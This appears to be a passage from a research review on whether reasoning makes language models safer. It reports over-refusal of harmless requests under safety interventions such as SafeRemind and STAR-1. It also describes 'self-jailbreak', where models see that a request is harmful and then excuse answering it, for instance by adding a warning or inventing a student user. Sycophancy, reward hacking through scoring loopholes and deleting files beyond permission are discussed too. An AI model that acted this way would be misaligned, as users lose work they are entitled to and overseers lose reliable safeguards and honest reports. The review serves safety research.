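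*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that reasoning causally influences refusal. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because this study selected requests on which different attempts at reasoning led to different outcomes, in order to locate the sentences that decide the outcome. For most requests, the outcome is apparently settled before the reasoning begins. A trigger for reasoning would be most useful on the minority that are still open, provided that the model isn't wrong about the settled ones.

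### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing a model's decisions with and without reasoning shows whether the reasoning as a whole, including the first fifth, improves them. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each request in each mode and took the majority verdict. The two modes gave the same verdict on 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. Where the verdicts differed, reasoning made three of the models more compliant and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. Reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

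In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection designed to get past models' safety training, and measured what share of the requests received a harmful answer.

| Model | Direct mode | Reasoning mode | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | 3.3 |
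| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | 10.6 |

Treating the two modes as independent samples gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for each difference. The increases for the smallest and largest models are therefore very unlikely to be chance, but the increase for the 14B model is less certain. A single automatic classifier judged all the answers, so a bias towards one style of answer could also have affected the comparison.

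The comparison used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether reasoning damaged the models' judgement or just made them more willing to answer everything. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning made the same 8B model more compliant overall, which fits the second explanation. A developer might welcome that change if their model refuses too many harmless questions.

In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) also switched reasoning on and off in the Qwen3 family, using 1,128 harmful requests balanced across six topics and three levels of risk. Reasoning made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, more dangerous. It made the mid-sized models safer, as they refused more often and gave less usable harmful detail. Reasoning also increased the risk from the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, which Gao and colleagues attribute to an "always-help" tendency, in which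 a capable model finds a legitimate purpose for a harmful request and helps with it.

The three models that Mao and colleagues tested all lie between these extremes in size, so the two sets of results seem to conflict. This may be because WildJailbreak's requests are designed to mislead, and a model that reasons about a misleading request may find more reasons to accept it. The two groups also judged the answers differently. Neither group tested which difference was responsible, so neither study shows that reasoning makes models of a given size safer or less safe in general.

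Qwen3's direct mode is also an imperfect baseline for answering without reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that this mode only partly suppresses reasoning on mathematics problems. If something similar happens with harmful requests, these experiments compare less reasoning with more, and removing reasoning entirely could have a larger effect.

These results are evidence against forcing a model to reason whenever a request looks dangerous, at least without checking how the reasoning affects its answers. By Mao and colleagues' figures, Qwen3-32B would have given about 212 more harmful answers in 2,000 requests under such a rule.

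### Self-jailbreak

Jailbreaking a model means getting it to ignore its safety training. Mao and colleagues use "self-jailbreak" for cases in which a model identifies a request as harmful in its reasoning, then overrides that judgement in later steps and gives a harmful answer. They distinguish this from harm misidentification, in which the model never identifies the harm.

The researchers divided each model's reasoning into initial risk awareness, risk analysis and choice of response, and used another language model to judge whether the first part identified the danger. Self-jailbreak, in which a model identifies the danger but still gives an unsafe answer, accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers in their main analysis and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In all five models whose self-jailbreaks they sorted by type, more than half of the cases were ones where the model seemed to treat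 adding a warning as enough. In most of the rest, the model invented an innocent purpose for the request, for example by supposing that the user might be a student. Confused logic caused 2% to 5% of self-jailbreaks.

The comparison between modes doesn't support the conclusion that reasoning causes most harmful answers. If 80% of Qwen3-32B's harmful answers in reasoning mode were self-jailbreaks, they would make up about 33% of all requests, but turning reasoning off lowered the rate of harmful answers by only 10.6 points. Unless the two modes fail on very different requests, the model was already disposed to answer most of the self-jailbreak requests harmfully and would have done so without reasoning.

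Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, used almost the same name for a similar finding. They studied models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, code or science, using no harmful material. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 test requests, and afterwards they did so for 60% to 95%. Between 20% and 60% of those harmful answers followed reasoning in which the model justified bypassing its own safeguards. Mao and colleagues reported a higher share, perhaps partly because they also counted answers that merely came with a warning.

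In more than 85% of the cases Yong and Bach identified, the model had correctly written that the request was harmful. When they asked the models directly whether each request was safe, the models called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This shows the models could recognise the harm when asked, but not that they would have done so in direct mode, where nobody asks. In one model, the researchers also tracked the internal signals for harmfulness and compliance from sentence to sentence. As the model made its excuses, the harmfulness signal weakened and the compliance signal grew. Restoring the harmfulness signal brought back refusals, so its decline was probably one cause of the harmful answers.

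*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that some poorly aligned models maintain a strong internal signal for refusal through most of their reasoning but lose it in the last few tokens before the answer. Better aligned models showed little or no drop in this signal. Cutting the poorly aligned models' reasoning short made them refuse more often.

Even when a model reasons, a person who reads the reasoning may get no warning of a harmful answer. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, scored the harmfulness of 15 models' reasoning and final answers on a scale from 1 to 5. In every model, the reasoning was on average slightly more harmful than the answers, by at most 0.03 points. But in some cases, which they call escapes, harmless-looking reasoning led to a seriously harmful answer.

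### Safety questions raised during reasoning

Some reasoning stops a model from answering harmfully. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) classified passages of models' reasoning as harmful, safe, neutral or self-questioning. In a self-questioning passage, the model might ask whether the request violates a safety policy. Such passages were common in reasoning that led to safe answers and almost absent from reasoning that led to unsafe ones. They were also the kind most likely to be followed immediately by a safe passage.

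One might expect a model to question itself when it is unsure. The researchers measured entropy just before each kind of passage. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours a few possible next words.

| Next passage | Average entropy before it |
|---|---|
| Safety question | 1.296 |
| Harmful | 1.451 |
| Safe | 1.482 |
| Neutral | 1.549 |

The model's questions to itself came when entropy was lowest. Kim, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model questions itself after it has committed to a course, not when it hesitates. If so, a trigger based on uncertainty would miss the moments when models check themselves on their own.

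A simpler explanation, however, is that these questions tend to open with stock phrases such as "Wait, let me think again", and a model about to write a stock phrase will have low entropy whether or not it has committed to anything. The difference is also only modestly significant (p = 0.032).

The researchers used the result to build SafeRemind, which measures entropy at the end of each line of reasoning and inserts a safety question whenever entropy falls below a threshold, up to a maximum number of times. On one set of harmful requests, SafeRemind raised a small DeepSeek-R1 model's share of safe answers from 45% to 90.5%. The trigger is outside the model's control, but it starts a particular line of thought within reasoning that is already under way.

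Ri and colleagues retested SafeRemind on their four models and also counted how many harmless requests the models refused.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% |

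Every model answered fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the increase in refusals of harmless requests was more than twice as large as the drop in answers to harmful ones. The inserted questions seem mostly to have made the models more cautious. If they had made the models think harder about each request, the models would probably have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Olmo and Phi-4-Reasoning, changes of direction that affected the answer also became much rarer.

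### Training models to recall written rules

The best case for reasoning as a safeguard comes from training models to use it for that purpose. In 2024, Guan and colleagues introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written safety rules and apply them before it answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual procedure:

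1. **Requests.** Developers collect harmful and harmless requests and label each with a safety category.
2. **Worked examples.** A reasoning model receives each request along with the rules for its category, and writes out its reasoning and a reply.
3. **Filtering.** The developers remove the rules from the examples, and another model filters out poor responses.
4. **Imitation.** The model in training learns to produce the reasoning and the reply from the request alone, so it has to supply the relevant rules from memory.
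5. **Reinforcement learning.** Many developers then train the model further with a reward for safe replies.

In Guan and colleagues' version, a model can learn from its own worked examples, but later groups have often used a stronger model to teach a weaker one.

Small amounts of such training can have large effects. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training of one model, which then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned about as well as before. Mao and colleagues had models rewrite the reasoning steps that had led them not to refuse, then trained them on the corrected reasoning. Qwen3-32B's average rate of harmful answers across five tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average score on mathematics, science and programming fell only from 85.8% to 84.9%. But those five tests contained only harmful requests, so a model that had simply become more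 cautious would also have done well.

Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the reasoning of stronger models and found that some of the old behaviour remained. The trained models still gave harmful answers to some requests. For many of these requests, the same model gave a safe answer in more than half of eight attempts. The harmful answers also resembled what the model would have written before this training.

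The researchers then generated eight answers to each request and chose one. Choosing the answer that least resembled the original model's internal state reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 28% to 35%, averaged over the models, on three sets of tests. Choosing the answer the model was most certain of raised it by 46% to 87%. This fairly directly supports the sceptics' claim that misaligned answers come easily. Confidence often identifies the better of several attempts in mathematics, but here it favoured the habits that the safety training was meant to replace. However, the models were small, and certainty was measured over complete answers, so it may not be available to a trigger that has to act before the model starts writing.

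Independent tests are less favourable to this kind of training than its developers' results. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 training examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons about requests using written safety policies. In Mao and colleagues' tests, training Qwen3-8B on it reduced harmful answers from 41.7% to 16.2%. In Ri and colleagues' tests, which used harder requests, harmful answers fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. The same training had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, raising harmful answers from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowering refusals of harmless requests from 44.9% to 14.8%.

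Two methods try to adjust the amount of safety reasoning to the request, which is the closest this research comes to adaptive reasoning. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained models partly on ambiguous requests that need thought. The models learned to reason longer about these, and they balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than the other methods compared. The other method, RAPO, rewards models for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk. When Ri and colleagues tested it on four models, two refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, while the other two answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. Phi-4-Reasoning, one of the latter, went from answering 47.3% of harmful requests to 55.4% and from refusing 38.5% of harmless ones to 53.4%. So far, matching reasoning to risk seems to work only for some models and some ways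 of training.

Training a model to recall rules while it reasons also makes a failure to trigger reasoning more serious, because the model may never check the rules on a request it answers in direct mode.

### Flattery, scoring loopholes and exceeding permission

Harmful requests are only one kind of case in which a model can act misaligned, and probably one of the easier kinds to notice. The harm is often clear from the request's wording, and developers train models specifically to look for it. The question about the café plan contains nothing alarming, so the fault would be entirely in the model's reply.

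The evidence on reasoning is more encouraging for flattery than for refusals. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested a range of models on factual and subjective questions and found that reasoning generally made their final answers less sycophantic. In three open models, they also found that sycophancy shifted during the reasoning rather than being fixed once the model had read the question. If this holds widely, the café may be a true missed case.

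In some of Feng and colleagues' samples, however, the model still gave the pleasing answer and used its reasoning to justify it with one-sided arguments, calculation errors or inconsistent logic. Models were also more sycophantic when the user appealed to authority and on subjective questions, which include most requests for an opinion on a plan. A flattering answer backed by several paragraphs of bad argument could mislead the man more than a bare "fortune favours the brave".

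It isn't clear that longer reasoning helps more than shorter reasoning. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest when they had to choose between honesty and deception, and that longer reasoning increased the effect. It explains this by arguing that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so generating more text tends to move a model away from deception whether or not it has weighed the moral arguments. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle both images and text, found only a weak relationship between reasoning length and sycophancy, and its direction varied between models and conditions. Even a trigger that always produced long reasoning would therefore not reliably reduce sycophancy.

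The sceptical argument fits best when a model exploits a scoring rule. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) observes that models cheat when finding the loophole takes less effort than doing the task. Its method, TRACE, cuts off a model's reasoning at various points, makes the model answer and records how soon the answers begin to earn the reward. Suppose an honest solver needs 80% of its reasoning to reach the right answer, while a cheat that has found the answer hidden in the problem's identification number needs 5%. If reward is plotted against the share of reasoning used, the area under the curve is 0.20 for the honest solver and 0.95 for the cheat. On mathematics, TRACE detected cheating more than 65% better than a large language model that read the reasoning for signs of it.

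As the sceptics argue, a trigger trained on the same faulty reward would learn to skip reasoning on these problems. But the low effort could also be a warning. If a separate estimate of difficulty, such as a probe trained on human ratings, indicates that a problem is hard but the model answers after one line of reasoning, something may be wrong. This check would not work for easy tasks or for flattering replies, which take no more effort than one would expect a candid reply to take.

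A model can also exceed its permissions, for example by deleting files when the user asked only for a list of them. None of the experiments described here tests this. It may be harder to detect than a harmful request, because the user's instruction can be innocent and the problem may arise only when the model chooses its next step, perhaps many steps into a task.

The comparisons of reasoning on and off also do not show whether a model would have started reasoning by itself, since the researchers chose the mode. Feng and colleagues' results make it plausible that reasoning would often improve the reply to the man with the café plan. They do not show whether an adaptive model would reason about his question at all, and a model that can give good advice when it reasons can still answer without reasoning.
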